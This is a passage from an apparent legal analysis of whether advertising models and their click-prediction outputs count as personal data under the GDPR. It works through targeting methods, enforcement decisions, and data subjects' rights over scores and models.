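Purtova argues that the purpose and result elements will eventually make all information personal data. When deciding whether a person is identifiable, the GDPR counts only the methods that someone is "reasonably likely" to use. Under the Working Party's purpose and result elements, a use or an impact need only be "likely", not "reasonably likely", which Purtova takes to be a lower threshold. Companies and cities also collect more and more data about people's surroundings and analyse it with software whose findings are hard to predict. If nobody can rule out that a piece of information will affect someone, it is safest to assume that it relates to that person.

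Purtova's example is the weather on Stratumseind, a street of bars in the Dutch city of Eindhoven. Sensors there record video and sound, track phones by their WiFi signals, and measure rainfall, temperature and wind. The city, the police and several companies set up the project partly to predict and prevent trouble, for instance by changing the street lighting. The rainfall figures relate to visitors by purpose, because they go into a database that the partners are likely to use to influence visitors' behaviour. The video and phone signals make the visitors identifiable. Purtova calls this playing devil's advocate, but considers it plausible under the Working Party's guidance that the rainfall figures are therefore personal data.

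If this reasoning is right about rainfall, it should be right about models too. But meteorologists measure rain for many reasons, whereas the firm trained the click model only to judge visitors.

Dalla Corte replies with his own rainfall example, in which a car insurer charges more in wet areas because rain causes accidents. A broad reading of the law would make an area's average rainfall the personal data of every customer who lives there, which he calls extreme, "if not plainly absurd". He proposes that information must be related to a person and not merely "relatable". Information that is not about someone would then become their personal data only when other information ties it to them in a specific use, and only while that use lasts.

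This explains why rainfall figures in a public table are not personal data, but it doesn't resolve the insurance example. An insurer that enters the rainfall figure beside a customer's name to set the premium links it to that customer, just as a lender links a neighbourhood's average income to a resident. If the average income becomes the resident's personal data, then the rainfall figure should also become personal data about the customer.

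The same reasoning would make the click model's parameters a91's personal data while the firm's software is using them to value a91's visit. If the firm takes part in 5,000 auctions a second and each calculation lasts two milliseconds, the software is valuing 5,000 × 0.002 = 10 visitors at any moment, on average. The model's three parameters would then be the personal data of about ten people, and of ten others a few milliseconds later, none of whom could do anything with the rights this gave them.

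Dalla Corte also quotes Zuiderveen Borgesius, who wrote that models for targeted advertising "do not relate to a specific person". Zuiderveen Borgesius added that once a company applies a model to someone, "the information" relates to that person because of its purpose or result. "The information" could mean the model or its output. The second reading avoids the problem of the ten visitors and agrees with the Austrian ruling.

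Dalla Corte also suggests asking whether somebody is processing personal data, instead of whether a piece of information is personal in the abstract, and this suggestion is more useful here. Running the click model on a91 processes a91's personal data, whether or not the 1.5 is itself personal data.

The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt questions Purtova's assumption that machine learning is unpredictable. Hildebrandt argues that sound research requires developers to specify a model's purpose in advance. If they did, it should be possible to separate information that is likely to affect people from information that isn't. Purtova answers that this won't help until specifying the purpose in advance becomes normal practice. The disagreement hardly matters for the click model, because the firm knew from the start that it would use the model on people.

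Purtova opposes narrowing the definition and argues that the law should offer some protection against any information that can affect people. Purtova reports a similar remark by Hildebrandt, that someone whom a city classifies as dangerous or depressed partly because of the weather needs protection from that use of weather information. But Purtova worries that the GDPR imposes much the same demanding duties on nearly all personal data. If those duties applied to everything, companies could not meet them, so they would settle for looking compliant and regulators would enforce the rules selectively. In the long run, Purtova would abandon the distinction between personal and other data and adjust the level of protection to the situation. Legislators could then regulate models without first deciding whose data they are.

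### Traits of a group and traits of its members

Some of the unease about models comes from the way they treat people as members of a group. In the late 1990s, the philosopher Anton Vedder distinguished two kinds of group profile. In a distributive profile, every member of the group has the trait described. In a non-distributive profile, the trait belongs to the group as a whole, and a given member may not have it.

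An example in the Working Party's opinion can illustrate the distributive kind. A woman called Gaia had haemophilia, a disease linked to a gene on the X chromosome, and the Working Party inferred that her son Titius has it. If all sons of women with the disease inherit it, then knowing that Titius belongs to this group is as informative as a diagnosis. The general rule about sons is still not his personal data, although the fact that Gaia had haemophilia is personal data about him because she was his mother.

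Most predictive models are non-distributive. If the firm shows its advert once to each of 40,000 evening sports readers, about 4,760 will click. That 11.9% rate is accurate for the group, but each reader either clicks or doesn't. Likewise, a lender may charge all 5,000 residents of a district extra because 4% of them default, although 4,800 never have.

This makes such a profile difficult to contest. A resident who has always repaid can show that the lender has the wrong address or has miscounted the defaults, but if the 4% is correct, the resident's record does not make it false. Vedder worried that information that no longer identified any individual could harm people in this way, and proposed a form of privacy that would cover it. Hildebrandt took up the distinction in *Profiling the European Citizen*, a 2008 book she edited with Serge Gutwirth, and warned that applying a non-distributive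 profile to one person may mean treating them as if they had a trait they lack.

Their work gives a good reason to regulate models, but it does not show that a model is the personal data of the people it is used on. If anything, it suggests the opposite. Vedder looked for a new kind of protection because rules about identifiable individuals did not cover group profiles. Dalla Corte similarly describes data protection as an individual right whose collective dimension is "currently marginal". That right does not protect people from inferences about a group until somebody applies those inferences to an identifiable member.

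For the resident who pays extra, that protection begins when the lender calculates the price. It may never begin if the lender stops lending in the district because of the 4%. All 5,000 residents would lose a source of credit, but none could ask for their score because the lender would not have scored them.

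## Which kinds of ad targeting process personal data?

An advertiser can choose where its adverts appear without knowing anything about the people who will see them. For example, the shoe company could pay for space beside articles about marathons. It could also ask a social network to find people who resemble its past customers, or have the advertising firm bid to show a91 an advert. The outputs of the models behind these methods can be about a page, an account, a visit or a whole campaign.

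### Adverts chosen by page content

In contextual advertising, software assigns a page a category based on its content. A simple version counts words, so an article that often mentions "marathon" and "trainers" is categorised as "running". A shoe company pays to advertise in that category, and every reader of the article gets the same advert, whatever they have read before.

The model here is a text classifier and its output is a label for an article, which the company can use without singling out a reader. The company does assume that people who read about running are likely to buy running shoes, but it would assume the same if it put up a billboard outside a stadium.

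Companies that sell contextual adverts can therefore fairly claim to choose them without using personal data, but delivering them may still involve it. The reader's browser requests the advert from a server, and the request carries an IP address, which may be personal data under *Breyer*. If the server logs the address beside the name of the article, the log shows what somebody read.

The classification is harder if the advertising firm ranks page-based adverts with a model trained on people's clicks. Suppose the firm stops using cookies to choose adverts but keeps its old click log, and uses the log to train a new model whose only inputs are the advert and the page's category. The model predicts that readers will click on the shoe advert in 3.2% of showings beside running articles and 0.4% beside recipes. If a click is worth €0.50, the firm bids 1.6 cents for a showing beside a running article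 and 0.2 cents for one beside a recipe.

The training involved personal data, because the log's cookie labels made the visitors identifiable. The finished model contains only averages from thousands of clicks, so it should pass the EDPB's test for anonymity. The 3.2% is the same for everyone who opens the article.

The better view is that the 3.2% is not any reader's personal data, because the advertising firm looks up the page and treats all of the page's readers alike. The mail-order company that judges a new customer by the payment record of their street also treats someone according to how other people behaved, but it looks up a particular customer's address and sets terms for that customer. A note that a91 was one of the page's readers would still be a91's personal data.

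The argument weakens if the firm adds inputs about the reader and still calls the system contextual, because it is then choosing adverts partly by who is reading. Suppose an article has 20,000 readers in an evening. If one in 200 lives in a certain town and one in 50 uses a certain model of phone, only about two readers are likely to match both descriptions. The firm also probably worked out the town from the IP address.

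### Interest segments

Social networks and advertising firms also put people into segments such as "interested in running", and advertisers choose which segments to reach. The EDPB's *Guidelines 8/2020 on the targeting of social media users* (2020) distinguish three kinds of data behind these segments. Provided data are what people actively disclose, such as the age on a profile. Observed data come from their use of a service or device, including the pages they visit and their location. Inferred data are what a company concludes from provided and observed data.

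In one of the EDPB's examples, Mrs Delucca often "likes" a gallery's posts of impressionist paintings. The social network concludes that she is interested in impressionism, and a museum selects that interest to advertise an exhibition. Whether the model is a simple rule about "likes" or a classifier with thousands of inputs, its output is a label on her account. The label describes her, the network uses it to decide what to show her, and she gets an advert that others don't, so all three elements are present.

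An inferred label can matter more than the facts behind it. In another example, Mr Leon follows sports results on several devices and visits gambling sites. The network infers that he is interested in online betting. It also lets advertisers target people who are likely to be impulsive and have lower incomes. A betting company selects these criteria.

According to the EDPB, an advertiser can be a joint controller even if it cannot see the personal data, meaning it shares responsibility with the network for deciding why and how to process the data. This can apply to the museum and the betting company, although they never learn who received their adverts, because their choice of criteria determines whose data the network will use. An advertiser's responsibility covers selecting the audience, showing the adverts and reporting the results, but not what the network did with the data beforehand.

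According to SCC Online, the EDPB published the final guidelines on 22 April 2021 and excluded a thorough analysis of people without an account from their scope. The final version kept the distinction between provided, observed and inferred data, according to the summary in Mishcon de Reya's *New EDPB Guidelines on targeted advertising to social media users* (2021). The visitor behind a91 has no account with the advertising firm, so the guidelines apply to that case only by analogy.

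During the consultation, the privacy campaign group noyb worried that the EDPB's neutral descriptions would look like approval of how networks had gathered the data. It urged the board to limit the guidelines explicitly to what happens after a certain point, and to say that it took no position on whether the gathering was legal.

In decisions dated 24 September 2026, the Berlin data protection authority reprimanded the CDU, SPD, Greens and Left Party under data protection law for targeting Facebook users by their political interests before the 2021 federal election. noyb (2026), which brought the complaints, reports that the authority found no legal basis for the parties' processing of personal data. A television programme had asked viewers to install a browser extension that recorded how advertisers targeted them, which let noyb trace adverts to specific people. The authority did not ban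 the practice outright. Rijo (2026), in *Berlin finds CDU, SPD, Greens and Left broke GDPR with Facebook targeting*, notes that the case against another party, the AfD, was still open.

These decisions go further than the Austrian affinity cases in one respect. Österreichische Post had attached political estimates to names in its own database. The German parties selected an interest and left Facebook to find the people, but the authority still held the parties responsible.

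A label can also come from a person's location. The EDPB gives the example of Mrs Michu, a tourist in Paris whose phone continuously reports its position to a social network. A pizzeria asks the network to reach people who are within one kilometre of it for the first time in six months. The network can apply this location rule to her only by checking her movements over those six months.

In 2026, the Irish regulator fined Google €403 million over its use of location data. This was one of the year's largest privacy fines. The findings concerned three features, including "Location History", between May 2018 and February 2020 (Duball, *Ireland's DPC fines Google 403M euros to close 2020 location data inquiry*). The Irish Times' *Irish data protection watchdog fines Google €403m over GDPR breaches* (2026) reports that users may not have known Google was using their location to influence them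 with adverts.

### *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*

If targeting involves personal data, the company needs one of the GDPR's legal bases for processing it. Companies have mainly relied on consent, on the need to perform a contract with the user, or on their own "legitimate interests", provided the user's interests and rights don't outweigh them. The choice has large commercial consequences because many people refuse consent if they can.

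*Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (CJEU, C-252/21, July 2023) began when Germany's competition authority ordered Facebook to stop combining data from its own network with data from other services, websites and apps without users' consent. Facebook used the combined data to personalise content and adverts.

The Court held that a company can rely on a contract to justify processing personal data only if the processing is objectively indispensable to the contract's main purpose. According to IEU Monitoring, the judges doubted that personalised content met this standard. They also held that Meta could not rely on personalised advertising as a legitimate interest without the user's consent, even though advertising pays for the network. Meta's dominant position was relevant to whether users had a free choice, but it did not automatically make their consent invalid.

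In *The CJEU’s Decision in Meta’s Competition Case*, Barczentewicz argues that the judgment did not settle whether Meta could ever rely on legitimate interests for personalised advertising. He stresses the difference between data from a company's own service and data from elsewhere. His argument has some merit, since the dispute was about combining data from many sources. But the Court's reasoning offers little support for relying on legitimate interests even when a network builds detailed profiles only from its users' activity on its own service.

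The court did not have to decide whether the data were personal, because Facebook tied them to users' accounts. The judgment matters here because a company that cannot easily justify targeted advertising without consent has much more to gain from arguing that a particular kind of targeting involves no personal data.

### Lookalike audiences

A lookalike audience consists of people who resemble an advertiser's existing customers. The shoe company might upload the email addresses of 2,000 buyers to a social network. The network matches the addresses with its accounts and compares the buyers' characteristics with those of its other users.

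Suppose 30% of the buyers follow a running club's page, compared with 3% of other users. A simple model gives each user a number of points for following such a page:

ln(0.30 / 0.03) = 2.3

Here ln is the natural logarithm, which turns the tenfold difference into points that the model can add to those for other characteristics. A user who does not follow a club gets ln(0.70 / 0.97), or −0.33 points. The network adds up each user's points for many characteristics, ranks its ten million users by their totals and offers the shoe company the top 1%, an audience of 100,000.

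The model is the list of points, and because it is calculated from the data of 2,000 buyers, each figure reveals very little about any of them. The output is a score for every account, predicting how closely the user resembles a shoe buyer. The network uses this score to decide whether to show the user the advert. Even if the user has never heard of the shoe company, the score therefore relates to them by its content, purpose and likely result, and the network can identify them through their account.

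The company may receive only the audience's size. That number, say 100,000 people, is a statistic, but the company also supplied the list and asked the network to use it. The EDPB treats an advertiser that uploads a list as a joint controller from the moment it sends the data to the network.

Uploading the list also affects the buyers on it. In an EDPB example about simpler list-based targeting, Ms Jones emails a bank to arrange an appointment about a mortgage but decides not to become a customer. The bank later gives her email address to a social network to show her ads. The EDPB concludes that the bank cannot rely on legitimate interests, because she would not reasonably expect this. The same reasoning presumably applies at least as strongly if the bank uses her address to find people like her.

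### Click prediction in an auction

When a91 opens a news page, the site offers the advertising space to an exchange. The exchange sends a bid request to many companies at once. The request typically includes the page's address, the IP address, device details and a cookie label or advertising ID. Each company looks up what it knows about that label or ID, decides what the space is worth and answers within a fraction of a second. The winner's advert loads with the rest of the page.

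The firm's model gave a91 an 11.9% chance of clicking. Suppose the shoe company now values a click at €0.50, half as much as before. The most the firm should pay is:

bid = click probability × value of a click

For a visitor at the baseline, that is 0.018 × 50 cents, or 0.9 cents. For a91 it is 0.119 × 50 cents, or about 6 cents. If an insurance company bids 3 cents for every visitor, the outcome depends on the model's output:

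| Visitor | Click probability | Shoe bid | Advert shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sports pages, not evening | 1.8% | 0.9 cents | Insurance |
| No sports pages, evening | 2.9% | 1.5 cents | Insurance |
| Sports pages, not evening | 7.6% | 3.8 cents | Shoes |
| Sports pages, evening | 11.9% | 6.0 cents | Shoes |

The firm bids more in the evening, but at this price only the reading history changes which advert appears. Someone who has not read sports pages gets the insurance advert at any hour.

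The 11.9% meets all three elements. Under the EDPB's definition of identification, a91 is identifiable even if nobody in the auction learns a name. *IAB Europe* supports the same conclusion when the bidder also has an IP address.

The Norwegian data protection authority examined such an auction in a decision of 2 October 2026. Norway is outside the EU but applies the GDPR. The case concerned Xandr, an advertising technology company now owned by Microsoft, and Grindr, a dating app for gay, bi, trans and queer people. The EDPB's *Norwegian DPA fines Xandr EUR 8 600 000 for unlawful processing of personal data* (2026) reports that Xandr processed at least the users' advertising IDs, IP addresses and the fact that they were using Grindr. The authority held that these were personal data and, because of what the app is for, data about sexual orientation.

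Xandr argued that it was following Grindr's instructions and that Grindr was responsible for obtaining consent (Rijo, 2026, *Xandr deleted Grindr records mid-probe, Norway's NOK 92m decision shows*). The Norwegian authority replied that Xandr made its own decisions about the data and profited from them, and that it could not transfer its legal duties by contract. It fined the company NOK 92 million, about €8.5 million, and Xandr can appeal.

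The authority found that the auction involved personal data without having to decide whether a click probability is personal data. A bidder therefore can't escape the GDPR by deleting its scores or using a very simple model, because it receives information about someone as soon as the bid request arrives.

*Privacy win* (noyb, 2026) calls the decision a major blow to the industry and says that large technology companies have lobbied to exclude online tracking IDs from the GDPR through the Digital Omnibus. The fine does not outlaw auctions, but valid consent is hard to obtain when a bid request may reach companies the user has never heard of.

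### Personalisation within one visit

A news site could choose adverts without tracking visitors from one day to the next. It could give each visitor a random session number on arrival and record which articles they open. A model would use those articles to predict how likely the visitor is to click on each advert. After the visitor opens three articles about running, the predicted probability of a click on a shoe advert might rise from 2% to 9%. The site would delete the session number and the list of articles when the visitor leaves.

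A company using this method can reasonably argue that it processes no personal data, provided it also discards the IP address, because it cannot recognise the visitor later, build a profile or find out a name. It might compare itself to a shop assistant who suggests socks to a customer looking at trail shoes.

The comparison with a shop assistant is not quite right in law, because the GDPR covers automated processing but not an assistant's passing observation that never enters a file. More importantly, the site has to distinguish this visitor from everyone else reading at the same time to show the socks to the right person. Purtova calls this session identification. It fits the definition in the EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation, which sets no minimum duration.

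On the civil-identity view, identifying someone requires a route to their name, so the 9% would not be personal data. It would relate to the visitor through its content, purpose and result, but the visitor would be anonymous. No CJEU judgment has had to choose between these views for a single visit. The EDPB's view seems preferable while the visit lasts, because the site does to the visitor on a small scale what an advertising firm does to a91.

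The sequence of articles a visitor opens could be personal data during the visit and become anonymous once the site deletes the session number. Many recorded sequences will still be unique, because a visitor to a site with 50 articles can open five of them in 50 × 49 × 48 × 47 × 46 ways, or about 254 million. But without the session number, the site cannot use a sequence to reach the visitor or treat them differently. The sequence remains personal data if it is unusual enough to lead back to the reader, or if another company's log does so.

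A site that chooses ads based only on the current article avoids most of this difficulty, because it doesn't need to track whether the same person opened the previous one.

### Interest groups computed on the user's device

Google tried to keep interest-based advertising while moving some of the work into its Chrome browser. Under its 2021 proposal, Federated Learning of Cohorts (FLoC), the browser would assign each user to a group of people with similar browsing histories. Websites would receive the group's number instead of tracking each person with a cookie.

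FLoC used a method called SimHash. The browser turned the name of each site visited that week into a fixed string of pluses and minuses, added the strings position by position, and kept only the sign of each total. With strings of four characters, it might work like this:

| Site visited | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running site | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| News site | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
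| Recipe site | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Total | +1 | −1 | +1 | +3 |
| Result | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

People who visited mostly the same sites would get similar results, so they could share a group. Google's trial had 33,872 groups, each with at least 2,000 people.

Google argued that people could hide in these crowds and that their browsing histories stayed on their own devices. A group of 2,000 is certainly too large for the group number alone to single anyone out, but a website receives that number from one browser, along with an IP address and perhaps a login. If a subscriber called Anna arrives with a group number common among runners, the site can record a probable interest in running against her name. That label is then her personal data, however many people share it.

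Companies could also use the group numbers to track people across websites. A person's group might change from week to week, so there are 33,872², or about 1.15 billion, possible combinations over two weeks. Far fewer would occur in practice because habits change slowly, but a sequence over several weeks could become rare enough for different sites to recognise the same browser.

Google excluded EU users from the trial and dropped FLoC in January 2022. It was replaced by Topics, a simpler system in which the browser chose five main interests each week from a public list of several hundred. A site could request up to three interests, one for each of the past three weeks. Different sites could receive different interests, which made it harder for them to recognise the same visitor across sites.

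Topics also replaced the real answer with a random one 5% of the time so that nobody could be certain a topic was true, but a site could still be nearly certain. Suppose the list has 470 topics and the browser's real answer would be "running" for 2% of people. The site receives a real "running" in 0.95 × 2%, or 1.9%, of cases and a random one in 0.05 / 470, or about 0.01%. A site that receives "running" can be more than 99% sure that it is the browser's real answer. Even a wrong label can be personal data, as the Austrian courts held.

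Another of Google's systems, Protected Audience, moved the auction into the browser. The shoe company's website could have the browser record that the user had looked at trail shoes. On a later visit to a news site, the browser would run the advertisers' bidding code and display the winning advert. If the click model had run in the browser, the 11.9% might never have left a91's device.

That design usefully reduces the number of companies that can read a91's history, but it does not change what the 11.9% is about or why the software uses it. Article 4(1) makes no exception for information on the user's own device. It is harder to say whether the controller would be Google, which designed the system, the advertiser, which wrote the bidding code, or both. Lacking access to the data would not by itself excuse either company, because the CJEU does not require access for joint responsibility.

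EU courts may never have to decide whether Topics and Protected Audience process personal data, because Google is retiring both. It announced this in *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies* (October 2025), citing "low levels of adoption" of these and several related systems that it is also retiring. Chrome scheduled their removal for July 2026. Google had originally planned to disable third-party cookies in Chrome by 2022 but gave up the plan in spring 2025, according to Winaero's *Google turns off key Privacy Sandbox technologies* (2025), so advertisers can still use cookies like a91 there.

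### Aggregate measurement of campaigns

After a campaign, the shoe company wants to know whether the adverts worked. For some purposes, it can just count clicks. If 40,000 showings produce 1,200 clicks, the click rate is 3%. Calculating this may not require a model, and the result describes the campaign. The company uses it to judge an advert rather than a person, and changing next month's budget will not affect anyone the company can distinguish from others.

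Counting orders takes more work because they have to be matched with earlier clicks. If a91 clicks on Tuesday and buys shoes on Friday, the advertising firm can use the cookie to match the two events and add one to the total. This matching processes a91's personal data, even if the shoe company receives only "36 orders". The EDPB similarly includes reporting among the operations for which an advertiser and a social network can be jointly responsible.

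Google's Attribution Reporting, which Google is also retiring, could match ads to purchases in the browser. For summary reports, the browser sent encrypted information about the purchase, and a separate service combined reports from many people and added random noise. If the noise typically shifts a total by ten, a result of 3,600 orders is still useful, but a result of 36 is not. Small advertisers therefore benefit from less noise, but reducing it weakens the protection for the people they advertise to. Winaero reports that Google will replace the system with an industry standard that also aggregates the results.

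Totals can reveal something about one person if the company divides them finely enough. Suppose a report shows that one order from a certain village followed a click on the advert, and the shoe company's records contain only one order from that village. The company then knows that this customer clicked, so for the company that line of the report is the customer's personal data.

The table below classifies the output of each system. Training the model or delivering the advert may involve personal data even where the output does not.

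| System | Model | Output | Is anyone singled out? | Elements met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page content | Text classifier | Category of a page | No | None |
| Page content ranked by past clicks | Average click rates | 3.2% for a page | No, if the inputs describe only the page and advert | Probably none |
| Interest segment | Rule or classifier | "Interested in running" | Yes, by account or cookie | All three |
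| Lookalike audience | Points learned from customers | Similarity score | Yes, by account | All three |
| Real-time auction | Click model | 11.9% for a91 | Yes, by cookie or advertising ID | All three |
| One visit | Click model using the pages opened | 9% for this visitor | Yes on the EDPB's view, while the visit lasts | All three |
| Groups on the device | Grouping rule or topic classifier | Group number or topic | Yes, once linked to one browser | All three |
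| Campaign totals | Usually none | 36 orders | Not normally | None |

### Reading a device requires permission anyway

A company that proves it handles no personal data may still need consent. Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, a separate EU law on electronic communications, requires anyone who stores information on a user's device, or reads information already there, to first explain why and obtain consent. There are narrow exceptions, such as storage strictly necessary for a service the user has requested. In *Planet49*, a 2019 case about a pre-ticked cookie box, the CJEU held that this rule applies whether or not the information is personal data.

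For example, a news site might place a cookie containing only "shoe advert shown twice", so that readers do not see the same advert all day. Thousands of browsers could hold the same text. Even if that made the cookie anonymous, the site would normally need consent to place it, because readers did not ask for the limit. A site that chooses adverts by page content and stores nothing on the device would find it much easier to comply.

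The French regulator has enforced these rules with large fines. In September 2025 it fined Google €325 million, partly over cookies placed when people created accounts, and the fashion retailer Shein €150 million over its cookies. A year later it fined the retailer Fnac €7 million because its app kept sending data after users had refused consent. *CNIL fines Fnac €7m after its app tracked users who refused consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 37,400 people a day used the app, and that the regulator required consent for trackers used to recommend products. Fnac had a month to comply, or it would face a penalty of €10,000 a day.

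The same rules would have applied to FLoC in the EU, even if no website could have connected a group number with a person, because Chrome calculated the number from the browsing history on the device and websites read it from the browser.

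## What rights does a person have over the output and over the model?

Suppose the person behind cookie a91 asks the advertising firm what it knows about them, why they keep getting shoe adverts and how to stop them. The firm has the person's reading history and a click probability of 11.9%, both of which are the person's personal data if the cookie makes the person identifiable. It also has the click model's three parameters, which probably are not.

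The letter needs to include the cookie label, "a91", which the visitor can copy from the browser's settings, because this firm can't identify the visitor from a name. Under Article 11 of the GDPR, a company that can show it is unable to identify the person making a request can refuse access, correction and erasure, unless that person supplies the missing information.

| Right | What it reaches if only the output is personal data | What it would add if the model were too |
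|---|---|---|
| Access | Reading history and any stored score | A copy of −4, 1.5 and 0.5, subject to trade secrets |
| Explanation | How a91's data led to a significant automated decision | Very little |
| Correction | Wrong inputs, and scores that depend on them | Parameters the firm had calculated wrongly |
| Erasure | Reading history and score | Possibly a parameter the firm uses for every visitor |
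| Objection to direct marketing | Any further marketing use of a91's data | Possibly the model's use in marketing to anyone |

### Access

Article 15 lets a91 obtain a copy of the personal data the firm is processing, along with information such as the purposes and the recipients. This right covers the 11.9% score, but a firm that deletes each score when the auction ends will seldom have one to provide. In that case, the copy may contain only a91's reading history.

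If the parameters were also a91's personal data, the firm would in principle have to send a91 a copy of them. With three numbers and a formula, a91 could recalculate the 11.9%, but would learn nothing from the millions of numbers in a large neural network.

### An explanation without a copy of the model

Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The GDPR lists this information separately from the personal data, alongside the purposes of the processing and the recipients of the data. A person can therefore learn how a model works even if the model is not their personal data, just as they can learn which company received their address.

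In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice considered how much a company must explain about an automated assessment. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet rated her not creditworthy. But the information the bureau gave CK, including a score, suggested that her credit was very good. Its only explanation was that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting".

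An Austrian court found in 2019 that this explanation was inadequate. The bureau added nothing, but Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the bureau had done enough. CK went back to court, where an expert listed what the bureau would have to give her, including her data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data would have produced the same value. The bureau would also have to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its answer.

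The Court of Justice held that CK could demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A company must explain even a complex model, and the explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough. The Austrian court might find it sufficient for the bureau to tell CK how far a change in her data would have changed the result.

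The Court reasoned that people can hardly contest an automated decision or give their point of view, as Article 22(3) allows, without understanding why the company made it. CK could rely on the ordinary right of access to check the data behind the score or to see the score the operator had actually used.

For the click model, an explanation of this kind might tell a91 that without the sports pages, the click probability would have been 2.9% instead of 11.9%. Anyone who knows that the firm uses a logistic formula can then work out the parameter for sports pages:

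ln(0.119 / 0.881) − ln(0.029 / 0.971) ≈ −2 − (−3.5) = 1.5

So a good explanation of a very simple model can reveal part of the model. A few such comparisons would reveal almost nothing about a neural network's parameters, but they would still show an applicant which facts had counted against them.

### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that trade secrecy allowed it to withhold further information. Austrian law supported this argument because it normally denied access that would compromise a company's trade secrets. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion. A company that considers the information secret must give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see.

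The Court did not say how that weighing should turn out. A company will probably find it easier to protect its exact formula than the main reasons for a refusal, because the Court does not consider a formula a proper explanation.

Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde, has since applied the judgment to a man who wanted an electricity and gas contract. Within one minute, the supplier sent him a welcome message and then a rejection, after automatically retrieving his score from the credit bureau KSV1870. The authority gave the bureau four weeks to explain, in terms an average person could understand, which of his data it had used, the statistical principles behind the score, how much each input mattered and what the score could mean for a contract.

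The authority also forbade the bureau to score him for automated decisions without his consent. The bureau can keep its model and go on scoring other people with it.

### When there is no right to an explanation

a91 probably cannot use Article 15(1)(h), because choosing a shoe advert is rarely a serious enough decision. The article requires an explanation "at least" for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, which leaves some room for a broader duty. However, Austria's Verwaltungsgerichtshof treats such a decision as a condition of the right.

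The Verwaltungsgerichtshof confirmed this on 11 June 2026 in case Ra 2026/04/0002, about the consumer whose score a mail-order company had looked up. The lower court had thought it enough that the score was a decisive factor for the credit bureau's customers in general. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof annulled that judgment because the lower court should have established whether the score had strongly influenced a particular decision about this consumer, and how that decision had affected him.

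This follows the wording of Article 22 closely, but it can make it hard for people to show that a decision was made about them. The man with the energy contract had a rejection message to show the authority. A shopper who is never offered the option to pay by invoice may not know that anyone made a decision, and the bureau may not know how the shop used the score. The best course is probably to ask the bureau which companies received the score, then ask those companies how they used it.

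### Correction

Article 16 lets people have inaccurate personal data corrected. If the firm has wrongly recorded that a91 opened sports pages, a91 can have the entry corrected, and the score then falls.

Correcting a prediction is harder. Wachter and Mittelstadt (2019), in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, distinguish inferences that people can check, such as an income bracket, from those they cannot, such as a forecast that someone will apply for a mortgage within two years. On their reading, the CJEU's case law leaves disputes about an evaluation to other procedures. The Article 29 Working Party was more generous, and thought a patient could add information to a profile that predicts heart disease.

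Companies sometimes revise a score even when no ruling requires them to. The man with the energy contract warned KSV1870 that he would sue to have any false or incomplete data corrected. The bureau treated this as a request for correction, reviewed his score by hand and gave him a better one.

The mistake may also be in the model. Suppose automated programs posing as sports readers had clicked on thousands of adverts, so the parameter for sports pages was 1.5 when it should have been 1. The correct sum for a91 would be −4 + 1 + 0.5 = −2.5, which gives 7.6%. a91 could argue that 11.9% is inaccurate even by the firm's own method, but the firm could correct only that score. If the parameter were a91's personal data, a91 could have it corrected for all visitors. That would be a welcome result, but a supervisory authority can also investigate a faulty model without classifying it as anybody's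 personal data.

### Erasure

a91 can have the score and the reading history erased on certain grounds, for instance if the firm no longer needs them or processed them unlawfully. It makes sense to ask for both, since the firm could otherwise recalculate the score.

Some commentators doubt that the right to erasure covers inferences at all, or think that the money a company spent producing them should count against erasing them. Wachter and Mittelstadt reply that nearly every company could cite commercial interests and costs, which would leave the right an "empty shell". They seem right, especially since the CJEU accepted in *Nowak* that a candidate may ask for an examiner's comments to be erased.

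The right to erasure can apply to personal data contained in a model. If a language model has memorised a woman's telephone number, retraining it without the web page that listed the number would remove it, provided the number appears nowhere else in the training data. Retraining may be very expensive, so developers have looked for cheaper techniques, known as machine unlearning, that remove the influence of particular records from a trained model.

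The EDPB suggests that developers let people report personal data that a model reproduces, with instructions for reproducing it, so that the developer can try unlearning techniques. It also suggests waiting a reasonable time between collecting data and training on them, so that people can object or ask for erasure first. Waiting may be more dependable than unlearning. *Position* (2025) defends unlearning as a tool for complying with AI rules, but acknowledges that several recent studies question whether it can achieve its goals, especially in generative models.

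### Objection to direct marketing

For a91, the right to object under Article 21(2) is the most useful of these rights. The firm can resist other objections by showing compelling legitimate grounds, but it must always accept an objection to direct marketing, including profiling for that purpose. If a91 objected, the firm would have to stop using the click model to choose adverts for a91, but it could still show a91 an advert that it shows to every reader of the same page.

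To respect the objection, the firm has to record it and recognise a91's browser. If a91 deletes all cookies, the firm will treat the browser as a new visitor and may resume the processing a91 objected to.

The objection should also stop the firm from using a91's records to train any new model for direct marketing, since that training also uses a91's data for marketing. It would not undo the training of the existing model.

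The right to object to direct marketing provides one of the best arguments against treating the model as a91's personal data. A court could refuse a91's request to erase a parameter on the ground that other people have an interest in it, but Article 21 does not allow interests to be weighed when the purpose is direct marketing. If the parameter were a91's personal data, a literal reading would let this one visitor stop the firm from using it in marketing to anyone. A court would surely look for a way to avoid that, perhaps by limiting the objection to marketing aimed at a91.

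### If the firm broke the law when it trained the model

None of these rights covers what happens if the firm had no right to use the click log in the first place. The Irish authority asked the EDPB this question, and the EDPB answered it with three scenarios in Opinion 28/2024.

If a model still contains personal data and the company that trained it goes on to use it, the original breach may make that use unlawful. This depends on the case, including whether training and use have separate purposes. If the company relies on legitimate interests for the later use, authorities should take the breach into account when weighing those interests against people's rights. If an authority orders the company to delete the data, the company can no longer process them in the model.

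When one company trains a model that contains personal data and another uses it, the second company should check where the data came from and whether an authority or court has found a breach. The checks should be more thorough if its use of the model is riskier for the people whose data was used to train it. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must declare that their systems comply with data protection law. Authorities may take this declaration into account, but it does not prove compliance.

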